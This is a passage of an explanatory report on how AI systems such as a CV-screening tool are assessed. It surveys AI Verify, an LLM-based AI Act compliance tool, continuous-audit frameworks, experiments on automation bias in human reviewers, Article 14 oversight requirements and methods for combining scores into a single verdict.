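| B | 78 | 0.85 |
| C | 70 | 0.95 |
| D | 72 | 0.80 |

Software can discard version D, because B is better on both measures, but it can't choose among the other three. Moving from A to B loses two suitable people and raises the ratio by 0.25, while moving from B to C loses another eight and raises it by only 0.10. Many employers would probably choose B. One that chose A would have to explain why two extra suitable people justified such a large gap between groups.

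Lee and Floridi tried five common algorithms on a sample of 100,000 US mortgage applications from 2011, half of them approved. The public data don't record credit scores or whether borrowers repaid, so the algorithms had to predict the lender's decision instead. An algorithm could therefore score well on accuracy by copying a prejudiced lender. Lee and Floridi say they were demonstrating a method, not measuring discrimination.

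Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for a US fair-housing organisation, applied the method to data from 2021. They argue that comparing different types of algorithm is an inexpensive way for a lender to look for a less discriminatory one, because it can do so before fine-tuning any of them. This is plausible, but the result depends on which algorithms the lender includes. If they all learn from the same biased records, even the best of the five may discriminate.

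### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify combines automated tests with a questionnaire. The government's media and technology regulator developed it and released it as open-source software in 2023. The software tests a model for fairness, robustness and explainability. The company using it also answers questions about its processes and provides documents as evidence for matters the software can't test, such as human oversight and accountability. Both sets of results go into one report. AI Verify doesn't set an ethical standard, so the reader has to decide whether the results are good enough.

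AI Verify's original tests suit models that classify or predict from tables and images. A tool that reads CVs with a language model needs different tests. The foundation that now maintains AI Verify provides these in a separate toolkit called Moonshot.

The foundation also ran an assurance pilot in 2025, pairing specialist testing firms with companies that had generative AI applications. The main lessons were about the work people had to do. Testers first had to work out which risks mattered in each use, and they couldn't expect suitable test data to exist already. The pilot also recommended checking the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and having people calibrate any language model used as a grader. Checking the intermediate steps would be especially useful for the CV tool, because the extracted text could reveal a garbled CV that isn't apparent from the final score.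 The lessons don't show whether the tested applications later caused fewer problems.

### Software that drafts the legal assessment

Software can also prepare the part of an assessment that people usually do by hand. Several online tools for the AI Act ask a fixed series of questions and apply fixed rules to the answers. *TAI Scan Tool* (Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the questions with a language model, partly to help small companies that have no lawyers.

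The tool has two stages. In the first, the user ticks boxes to say whether the system counts as AI under the Act, does anything the Act prohibits, or has a high-risk use. In the second, the user states whether the company is a provider or a deployer and describes the system's field, type, input data and purpose. The software finds articles of the Act that are close in meaning to the description and gives them to a language model, which suggests a risk level and lists relevant articles. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent legal duties.

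Davvetas and colleagues tried four scenarios:

| Scenario | Suggested risk level | Weakness in the list of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of real-time remote biometric identification | Prohibited (correct) | The article on prohibited practices came ninth out of ten |
| Provider of a system that manages digital infrastructure | High (correct) | None obvious |
| Deployer of the same system | High (correct) | It included the article on providers' duties |
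| Provider of software that controls video game characters | Low (correct) | All ten articles concerned high-risk systems |

Four correct answers are encouraging but weak evidence. A tool that was right half the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all four right, and two of the scenarios involved the same system. The researchers plan a larger, quantitative test.

The lists of articles are more worrying. Davvetas and colleagues think the software favours articles about high-risk systems because the Act discusses such systems so often. A lawyer would quickly see that most of those articles don't apply to a video game, but the tool is meant for small companies without a lawyer, and they might not notice.

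The tool would also be of little use to the CV vendor. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the vendor would tick that box in the first stage, and the interface wouldn't let it continue to the second. The vendor would get a correct warning that its system is high-risk, but only because it had ticked the right box, and it wouldn't get a list of its duties. The researchers ran their tests directly on the software behind the interface. Only the video game could have passed through the interface itself.

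A more traditional approach is to describe AI systems in standard terms that software can match to the Act's categories. McCormack and Bendechache class one such vocabulary, VAIR, as semi-automated. Davvetas and colleagues consider fixed rules error-prone and hard to maintain, and a language model can handle descriptions that the rule writers didn't anticipate. But fixed rules give the same answer every time, and a lawyer can trace a wrong answer to the rule that caused it. Davvetas and colleagues didn't run a rule-based tool on their four scenarios, so their test doesn't show which approach makes fewer mistakes.

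### Continuous assessment

Results from any of these methods can be out of date a week later. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that periodic audits can't keep up with AI agents, some of which exist for only seconds. They want assessors to copy cybersecurity teams, which moved from occasional checklists to constant monitoring of whether their defences work.

To find out whether existing frameworks could support this, they searched for published methods of auditing AI. The search returned 20,973 records, including 1,904 duplicates. Screening reduced the rest to 124 articles. They excluded 111 of these, mostly because the articles were about using AI in auditing rather than auditing AI, which left thirteen frameworks.

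They scored each framework on governance, operations and audit. Governance here covers claims, risks and thresholds, operations covers the collection of evidence, and audit covers the procedure for reaching a verdict. Each score is a level from 0 to 5:

- Level 0: the framework doesn't define a process.
- Level 1: it relies on static documents, such as checklists.
- Level 2: it defines risks and controls, but people still collect the evidence by hand.
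- Level 3: it specifies evidence in a form that software can read.
- Level 4: it specifies reusable rules, a continuous flow of evidence and a calculation that turns the evidence into a verdict.
- Level 5: organisations can share the results, and AI agents can carry out the audit.

A framework earned credit only for something it actually provided. Advice to keep a register of risks didn't count, for example, but a template for one did. To be ready for continuous assessment, a framework needed level 4 in all three areas, and none of the thirteen achieved this. Some of the scores were:

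| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| capAI | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ALTAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z-Inspection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAO, which records accountability information as linked data | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hybrid-DLT, which keeps audit logs on a blockchain | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hybrid-DLT scored 4 for operations, the only 4 in the set, and no framework scored above 2 for audit. The frameworks that collect evidence automatically have no rules for judging it. People have to collect the evidence for the frameworks with better rules.

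The ladder measures readiness for automation, not how well a framework finds faults, so ALTAI, a checklist for people to discuss, was bound to score low. The thirteen frameworks don't include AI Verify or commercial monitors such as SageMaker's, so the finding applies to published audit frameworks and not to everything companies can use. The paper is also inconsistent about the tenth framework, which is by Akula and Garibay in its list of thirteen but by de Boer and colleagues in its table of scores.

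### The proposed cycle and the Copilot example

Lupo and colleagues' own framework, TAIP, has three steps. First, managers make a claim about a system, such as that it protects personal data. Assessors divide the claim into objectives and risks, connect each risk to a test, and set weights and pass marks. Second, software collects the test results, calculates a weighted average for each risk and compares it with the pass mark. It then repeats the calculation at each higher level until it has a score for the whole claim. Third, the software compares that score with limits managers have set and assigns a green, amber or red status. The cycle repeats on a schedule or whenever something important changes, such as the language model behind the CV tool.

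The worked example concerns an invented Australian firm with 2,000 staff. It is introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, along with an agent that answers questions about company policy. The firm's claim is that both protect data and resist attack. Seven tests fall under two risks:

| Risk and weight | Test scores and weights | Risk score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of sensitive data (60%) | File labelling 0.78 (35%), rules against data loss 0.85 (35%), logging 0.95 (20%), control of outside AI apps 0.90 (10%) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
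| Hostile instructions and misuse (40%) | Simulated attacks 0.70 (50%), live protection 0.80 (30%), access control 0.90 (20%) | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The second risk fails because three of ten simulated attacks succeeded. But the overall score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77, or 81.8%, which is above the board's limit of 80%. The status is therefore "Green with Exceptions", and the firm has to repair the weakness.

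That verdict would have changed if one more of the ten attacks had succeeded, because the overall score would have been 79.8%, below the board's limit. The simulated attacks are the only test of whether the system can be made to misbehave. The other six tests mostly check that protections are in place, which is easier to automate but doesn't show that the protections work.

Lupo and colleagues then scored TAIP on their own ladder and gave it level 4 in all three areas. They acknowledge that a ladder they designed could favour their framework, and argue that its strict evidence rules reduce this risk. The risk remains, because the same people decided what level 4 requires and whether TAIP meets it. A framework can also earn credit on the ladder for specifying a process that nobody has built. The researchers still list a working implementation as future work, and the Copilot example is a calculation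 for a fictitious firm. TAIP is still a conceptual method by McCormack and Bendechache's definition, although a finished version would be semi-automated.

### Whether combination removes the weaknesses

Dividing the work between software and people solves some problems. Software can repeat a test every night, which would be impractical for a team of reviewers. People can add a requirement that has no standard metric, as the loan officers wanted to do with affordability. The mortgage method also requires a decision-maker to state a preference that a default setting would have hidden.

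An employer that wants to keep its CV tool can still set a generous pass mark, just as it can give generous answers to a questionnaire. The software then applies that pass mark consistently, which makes the result look more objective than it is. The software also can't detect problems it has no test for, so if nobody has connected a test to the garbled two-column CVs, the status stays green however often the cycle runs.

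Combining human judgement with automation can also make a mistake worse. A user who gives a feature the wrong weight affects everyone the model scores afterwards, rather than the one person affected when a reviewer misjudges an application. Half of the people who changed the loan model lowered its fairness ratio, and a live system would have applied their changes to every later applicant.

Neither Davvetas and colleagues nor Lupo and colleagues compared their design with a purely manual or purely automated assessment of the same system, so there is little evidence on whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. Until there is, an employer can at least record who chose the metrics and pass marks and why, and require a second person to approve any later change.

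## What human reviewers add and where they fail

"Human oversight" can mean two jobs. An assessor judges the output of an assessment tool, for example by deciding whether the results of a bias test on the CV tool are good enough. A recruiter who reads the CV tool's rankings and decides whom to interview is supervising the AI system in use. Most experiments concern supervision, where people receive advice on one case at a time and accept or reject it. Only a few study work similar to the assessor's.

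Recruiters and doctors who use AI, like assessors of AI systems, have to decide whether a machine's answer is right. But an assessor usually judges a whole system, has days rather than minutes, and often has no correct answer to compare a verdict with. Experiments on recruiters or doctors can therefore show how an assessor might go wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Which decisions need a person each time

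McCormack and Bendechache call a human in the loop essential to evaluation. The usual argument rests on four claims: metrics conflict, so somebody has to choose between them; setting thresholds involves value judgments; which results matter depends on context; and somebody has to be accountable for the verdict. All four seem true, but not all of them show that a person must take part in every assessment.

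The employer can choose between conflicting fairness metrics and set the pass mark once, before anyone runs a test, and write both decisions down. Software can then apply them every month. A person who reconsiders either decision at each assessment can change it to hide an unwelcome result. Somebody should revisit the rules when the use changes, for example if the employer starts using the tool for promotions.

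Context is harder to handle in advance. A rule can cover problems people foresee, such as ratios based on very few applicants, but nobody would have written a rule about two-column CVs before discovering that the tool garbled them. A person who knows the business might recognise that this month's low ratio came from a job advert that reached many unqualified people. This is the best reason to have a person look at each assessment, though it justifies looking for things the software doesn't test, not second-guessing its arithmetic.

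Accountability requires a named person, but that person can be responsible for either a single result or the rule used to decide it. For example, the manager who approved the pass mark can be responsible for every verdict based on it. Having someone sign each report is useful only if that person can refuse to sign.

### Judging an assessment tool's output

Suppose the vendor uses a language model to grade the CV tool's rejection letters and asks people to check the grades. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with 410 online workers, who labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or ignore them.

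Majorities of people who had seen GPT-4's suggested labels chose 81–87% of them, compared with 40% for majorities who had not. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.79 when its labels were graded against those chosen by people who had seen its suggestions, and 0.47 when the same labels were graded against those chosen without them.

The reviewers don't seem to have been careless, since they took at least as long as the unaided workers and failed comprehension checks about as often. People often disagreed about these themes, so the unaided labels weren't fully reliable, and some of the changes may have been improvements. But a vendor who reports that reviewers "confirmed" most of the model's grades has much weaker evidence than one whose reviewers graded the letters without seeing the model's grades.

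Reviewers also miss errors on tasks that have a correct answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of the typing errors but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The mistakes that matter most in an assessment probably resemble the second type, such as a correctly calculated ratio that compares the wrong groups.

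Some participants had to replace each figure they rejected with the right one, and they rejected fewer. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning that extra effort discourages correction. The effect on quality was less clear, because these participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

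Both experiments used online workers. Professional assessors might do better, but the data scientists who misread explanation charts show that expertise does not always prevent mistakes.

### Supervising a system in use

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as interviewing an unsuitable applicant because the tool ranked them first. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine didn't flag, such as a strong applicant ranked 200th whose CV nobody opens.

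AI suggestions can strongly affect reviewers' accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap reflects help from correct suggestions, so the gaps don't measure only the harm from wrong ones.

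People also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment didn't test errors of omission, so it can't show whether people would have noticed problems that the AI missed.

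The experiment closest to our CV tool comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 528 Germans and Italians add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They trained models to predict these results from personal details. They then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them partly according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

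About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those two groups which kind of AI they had. Even when the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

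| Task and AI | Average result of applicants the professionals chose | Average result of applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |

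Without AI, the professionals chose no better than random, and the AI's advice barely improved their choices. The AI's lead may be overstated, because the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants.

Although the professionals rejected much of the advice, the generic AI still made their choices more discriminatory in some ways. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over a comparable man about 54% of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues' conference paper on the experiment, reports that the generic AI turned this into discrimination against women. The full report's summary makes the same claim, but its detailed results show that reversal only among male professionals. The generic AI also shifted choices away from Italians. The fair AI removed the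 gender gap, but Germans remained as biased against Italians as without it.

The professionals had little insight into this. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, and how much they said they relied on the advice was not significantly related to how often they followed it. An employer therefore can't find out whether recruiters defer to the CV tool by asking them. However, the experiment was a simple game based on six facts about each applicant, and recruiters with full CVs would have better reasons to disagree with a ranking.

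*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

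The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research team tested both situations with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
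| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The results varied widely between experiments, and AI has improved a lot since 2023, so people probably outperform it at fewer tasks now. For an assessment, the finding supports giving people the parts they do better than software, such as noticing an unfamiliar kind of fault, but not letting them adjust a correctly calculated ratio because it looks wrong to them. It also doesn't apply to value judgments, such as where an employer sets a pass mark, because these can't be scored for accuracy.

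### The case against relying on oversight

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause. Green wants institutional oversight instead, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works before the public reviews the proposal.

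Supervision does sometimes work. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. But it also reports the researchers' own experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that recruiters will catch the CV tool's mistakes unless it has tested whether they do.

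Green's critique is about supervision, and the proposed remedy depends on assessment, because somebody still has to judge whether an agency's evidence is good enough. The critique is therefore a reason to put more effort into assessing a system before anyone uses it, but it doesn't show that people will do this well.

### When reviewers disagree

The verdict can also depend on who the reviewers are. McCormack and Bendechache report that engineers, legal experts and users need different levels of transparency. An engineer might want the CV tool's version history, a lawyer might want records that would help in a discrimination case, and a rejected applicant might want to know which missing qualification mattered. These needs don't have to conflict, because the vendor can meet them with separate documents.

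Disagreements about fairness are harder to resolve because everyone is judging the same ranking. McCormack and Bendechache also found that AI and law experts differ from lay people in what they consider fair. Clinicians thought context was essential to deciding what counts as a fair result. The cross-country study of loan decisions suggested that nationality can matter too. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. A panel drawn from one office might therefore see nothing wrong with a ranking that favours people like its members.

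An employer's staff can't stand in for applicants either. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. The interviewees volunteered, so they may not be typical, but most recruiters have similar reasons to go along with their employer.

A mixed panel also needs information that all its members can understand. The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study wanted domain experts to help tailor a fairness analysis, but often found the toolkits' terms unintuitive even for themselves. They wanted charts and dashboards to help them explain the results to colleagues who weren't engineers.

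Agreement among reviewers can also be misleading. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels when unaided and 38% when the screen had already highlighted them. If every reviewer sees the same output first, their agreement may show only that it influenced them all. An assessor should collect their judgements separately and record who disagreed and why.

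### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and detect unexpected behaviour. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate".

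For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some uses in areas such as policing and border control are exempt. This rule doesn't apply to the CV tool, so one recruiter is enough.

The requirement about automation bias is the weak point. Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and a vendor might try to satisfy this requirement with a warning in the manual. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the Act to require tests of whether oversight works. The vendor could run such a test by planting wrong rankings to see whether reviewers catch them. It has some time to prepare, because a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

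### Conditions that improve review

There is fairly good evidence that making people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research that found this. An assessor could grade a sample of rejection letters before seeing the language model's grades, and a recruiter could rate a few CVs before seeing their ranks. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a similar process into a diagnostic system that they tested with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments.

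Recording the first judgement also helps measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure of how often a person who was right at first switches to the machine's wrong answer. But deciding first helps only if the reviewer can do the task, and the professionals who chose applicants without AI did no better than chance.

Training people about AI is not enough to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained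 physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped. Experience in the task seems useful, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than inexperienced ones.

Reviewers also need output that they can check easily. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. For example, a reviewer can easily check a note that points to the line in a CV where a certificate appears, but not a list of Shapley values.

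The evidence on how time affects reviewers is mixed. Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, but *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that time pressure has different effects in different studies. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, though slower participants were more accurate once the analysis controlled for other factors. Participants sceptical of AI were also more accurate, while a small bonus for the top 10% made no difference. An employer should still give reviewers enough time to open the CVs, and should make accepting a ranking take as much effort as rejecting it, for example by asking for a short reason either way.

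Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject results, but having it doesn't ensure that they reject the right ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were free to overrule the AI and did so partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, they asked for guidance on when to overrule it and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. An employer could provide both by writing rules for when to overrule the tool, logging the reason for each override, and running the same bias tests on recruiters' final choices as on the tool's rankings.

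## Combining separate results into one verdict

After an assessment, an employer may have an impact ratio, a robustness score, a completed questionnaire and a reviewer's report on the CV tool, but it still has to decide whether to buy it. Regulators also need a yes or no, since a high-risk system either passes its conformity assessment under the AI Act or doesn't. If the provider later changes the system, somebody has to decide whether the change is a "substantial modification", which legally creates a new system that needs a new assessment.

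A single score helps buyers compare products only if it counts things they care about. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a vendor that offers airports two face-recognition systems with the same accuracy. One is faster and costs more, and the vendor justifies the price with its own "system operational adequacy" index, which includes speed. The officials reply that the extra speed makes no difference to passengers who are queueing anyway.

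### Four choices behind a total

Suppose two CV tools have these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tool | Fairness | Robustness | Transparency | Average, equal weights | Average, fairness counts half | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.6 |

X wins if the three criteria have equal weights, but Y wins if fairness has half the weight and the others a quarter each. The lead changes when fairness reaches 40% of the weight, however the assessor divides the rest. How the assessor combines the scores also matters, since Y wins if each tool is judged by its weakest score.

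The effect of equal weights depends on how each score is scaled. The fairness score might be a selection-rate ratio, for which 0.5 is very poor. If the assessor rescales it so that a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0 and a ratio of 1 stays at 1, X's fairness score falls from 0.5 to 0 and Y's from 0.8 to 0.6. With equal weights, Y then scores higher overall, by 0.63 to 0.57. The number of questions can also act as a hidden weight, as in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where a topic with more indicators counts for more.

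The fourth choice is how to treat missing evidence. Suppose nobody has tested Y's transparency. If the assessor averages the other two scores, Y gets 0.75 and beats X, so Y's vendor gains by withholding a mediocre result. If the missing score counts as zero, Y gets 0.50. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for checking AI agents' test results, similarly counts a result as a failure if nobody can regrade it. This removes the incentive to withhold evidence, but it can penalise a vendor whose supplier hasn't provided the evidence.

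Changing the weights can change which model ranks first with real data too. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, used published scores for eight language models from 2023 on eight measures. With 60% of the weight on three robustness measures, GPT-4 narrowly came first. With equal weights, Llama-2 came first, more than five points ahead of GPT-4. An assessor can avoid weights by discarding only models that another model beats on every measure, but this removed just one of the eight.

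Steinle's solution is to draw many random sets of weights and report how often each model comes first. If every combination of weights is equally likely, X beats Y 64% of the time. This is a useful check on how much a verdict depends on the weights, but it isn't a reason to choose X, because an employer that cares a lot about fairness should ignore weights it would never choose.

### When a strength hides a failure

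X has a respectable average because its robustness and transparency make up for its poor fairness. This effect is called compensation, and changing the weights can't eliminate it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. If fairness has weight *w*, a tool that scores 0 on fairness and 1 on everything else averages 1 − *w*, while a tool that scores *b* on every criterion averages *b*. The first tool ranks higher whenever *b* is less than 1 − *w*. If fairness has a third of the weight, for example, the first tool gets 0.67 and ranks above one that scores 0.6 throughout. A larger weight makes such cases rarer, but only a weight of 100% rules them out.

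Some schemes therefore limit how far a strong score on one check can make up for a weak score on another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* requires a result to pass all four of its checks, including whether regrading confirms a pass and whether the result is stable when the agent repeats the task.

*AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores into a weighted total, but caps the total at 30 out of 100 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. A small drop in one critical score can therefore cause a large drop in the total. If security had a tenth of the weight, an agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else would get 93, but lowering its security score to 29.9 would reduce the total to 30. The default weights also still need calibrating against evidence.

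*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* averages consistency, robustness and predictability but treats safety as a separate constraint, because an agent can score high on safety despite rare, severe violations. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that does the worst possible damage in 1% of runs would score 0.99, and including that score would probably raise its average.

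### Scoring a graph of requirements

Papademas and colleagues try to make assessment less subjective by using two algorithms from web search. PageRank scores a web page by the links it receives, and links from important pages count for more. TrustRank starts from pages that people have judged trustworthy and spreads trust along their links. The proposed method replaces web pages with ALTAI's requirements and the parts of an AI system:

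1. The assessor divides a requirement into aspects. Transparency, for example, consists of traceability, explainability and communication.
2. The assessor lists the system's components and draws arrows to show how they and the aspects depend on one another. The arrows run towards the components to assess those, or towards the aspects to assess those instead.
3. PageRank scores how central each item is to the graph.
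4. The assessor chooses items to treat as trustworthy, and TrustRank scores how well the others are connected to them.
5. The assessor compares the two scores. A component with a much higher PageRank than TrustRank score is important but poorly connected to trusted items, so it needs monitoring. One with two high scores is both important and trustworthy.

PageRank repeatedly calculates

PR(*p*) = (1 − α) / *N* + α × Σ PR(*q*) / *L*(*q*)

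until the scores settle. *N* is the number of items, the sum covers every item *q* with an arrow to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of arrows leaving *q*. The constant α is usually 0.85. In the paper's version of TrustRank, the first term is 1 − α for trusted items and zero for all others. Both algorithms rescale the scores so that they sum to 1.

In tests on two invented graphs, the method's results depended heavily on which items were trusted. In the robustness graph, one component scored 0.186 when the trusted items were accuracy and reliability. Replacing accuracy with the fallback plan halved that score to 0.093. In the transparency graph, PageRank scored traceability well above explainability (0.34 to 0.19), but TrustRank reversed the order (0.11 to 0.27) when three particular components were trusted.

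The gap between the two scores can also be misleading. When the researchers treated every item in the robustness graph as trusted, the same component still had a PageRank score of 0.338 and a TrustRank score of 0.178. A gap that large would suggest that the component has weak connections to trusted items, which is impossible when all the items are trusted. The scores probably differ because the formulas give different weight to the starting values.

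More fundamentally, the graph contains no evidence of how well any component works. The CV tool's text extractor can score highly because most of the tool depends on it, even if it garbles every two-column CV. The assessor must still choose the components, the arrows and the trusted items. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that connections alone can't fully capture trustworthiness and that they lacked detailed data on real systems. The method might help an assessor decide which components to test first, but it can't replace the tests. Because the scores in every graph sum to 1, they also don't show whether the whole system is good enough.

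### A profile without a total

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, avoid a total altogether. An expert who knows the system rates it for a particular task on five dimensions, each with four levels: not addressed, basic, systematic and comprehensive. The researchers, mostly from two US national laboratories, rated two systems as examples:

| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions | PhaseNet, detecting seismic waves in Italian recordings |
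|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

Within each dimension, meeting one criterion also cannot compensate for missing another, because the model requires a system to meet all the criteria for a level. PhaseNet stayed at level 1 for bias and robustness because nobody had estimated its robustness, although researchers had identified sources of bias.

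For performance and bias, the levels mostly describe how well people have measured a system, not how good the results are. A vendor that measured its CV tool's bias thoroughly and told recruiters that the selection-rate ratio was 0.4 could earn a higher level than a vendor that had never checked. The level is useful information, but an employer that read "level 3 for bias" as "fairly unbiased" would be misled.

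Averaging the levels would make little sense because the step from 1 to 2 may not be equal to the step from 3 to 4. Steinmetz and colleagues expect users to decide which levels their task requires, and say that level 4 is often unnecessary. They admit that the criteria are somewhat subjective and report no test of whether two experts would give the same ratings.

### Declaring the weights

Ferrario accepts that weights will differ between uses, but wants providers to declare and justify their weights, metrics and combination rule in a standard format. Providers would use the same rule after each update, so an auditor could tell whether a score changed because the system had changed or because the provider had calculated it differently. The proposal is conceptual, but declaring weights takes little effort and makes it harder to choose them after seeing the results.

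Ferrario also wants providers to combine the results into an overall level, like Euro NCAP's star ratings for cars. A temporary dip in one criterion could be tolerable if the others stayed high, while a fall to a lower overall level would prompt a new assessment. This would avoid expensive reassessments over small fluctuations, but it would again let high scores compensate for low ones. Suppose an update changes the CV tool's scores from Y's to X's. With equal weights, its average rises from 0.70 to 0.73 while its fairness falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a monitor that tracks only the average raises no alarm.

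An overall level is also hard to reconcile with the AI Act. An unplanned change is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, and that definition has no provision for offsetting a failure on one requirement with an improvement on another.

### When one requirement costs another

Combining scores is harder because improving one can lower another. For example, improving privacy can reduce fairness. The CV vendor could protect past applicants by tuning its model with differential privacy, which limits how much each record can influence the model and adds random noise during training. The noise is most likely to obscure patterns found in only a few records, so the model can lose the most accuracy for small groups.

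Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained neural networks with and without differential privacy on six datasets. With differential privacy, overall accuracy fell on all six. The accuracy gap between groups widened on four, though one of those compared handwritten digits rather than people. In the same models, the gap in selection rates widened on only two of the five datasets where that measure applied. Choosing training settings for the private models reduced the accuracy gap on three datasets, but didn't reliably make them as fair as models trained without differential privacy.

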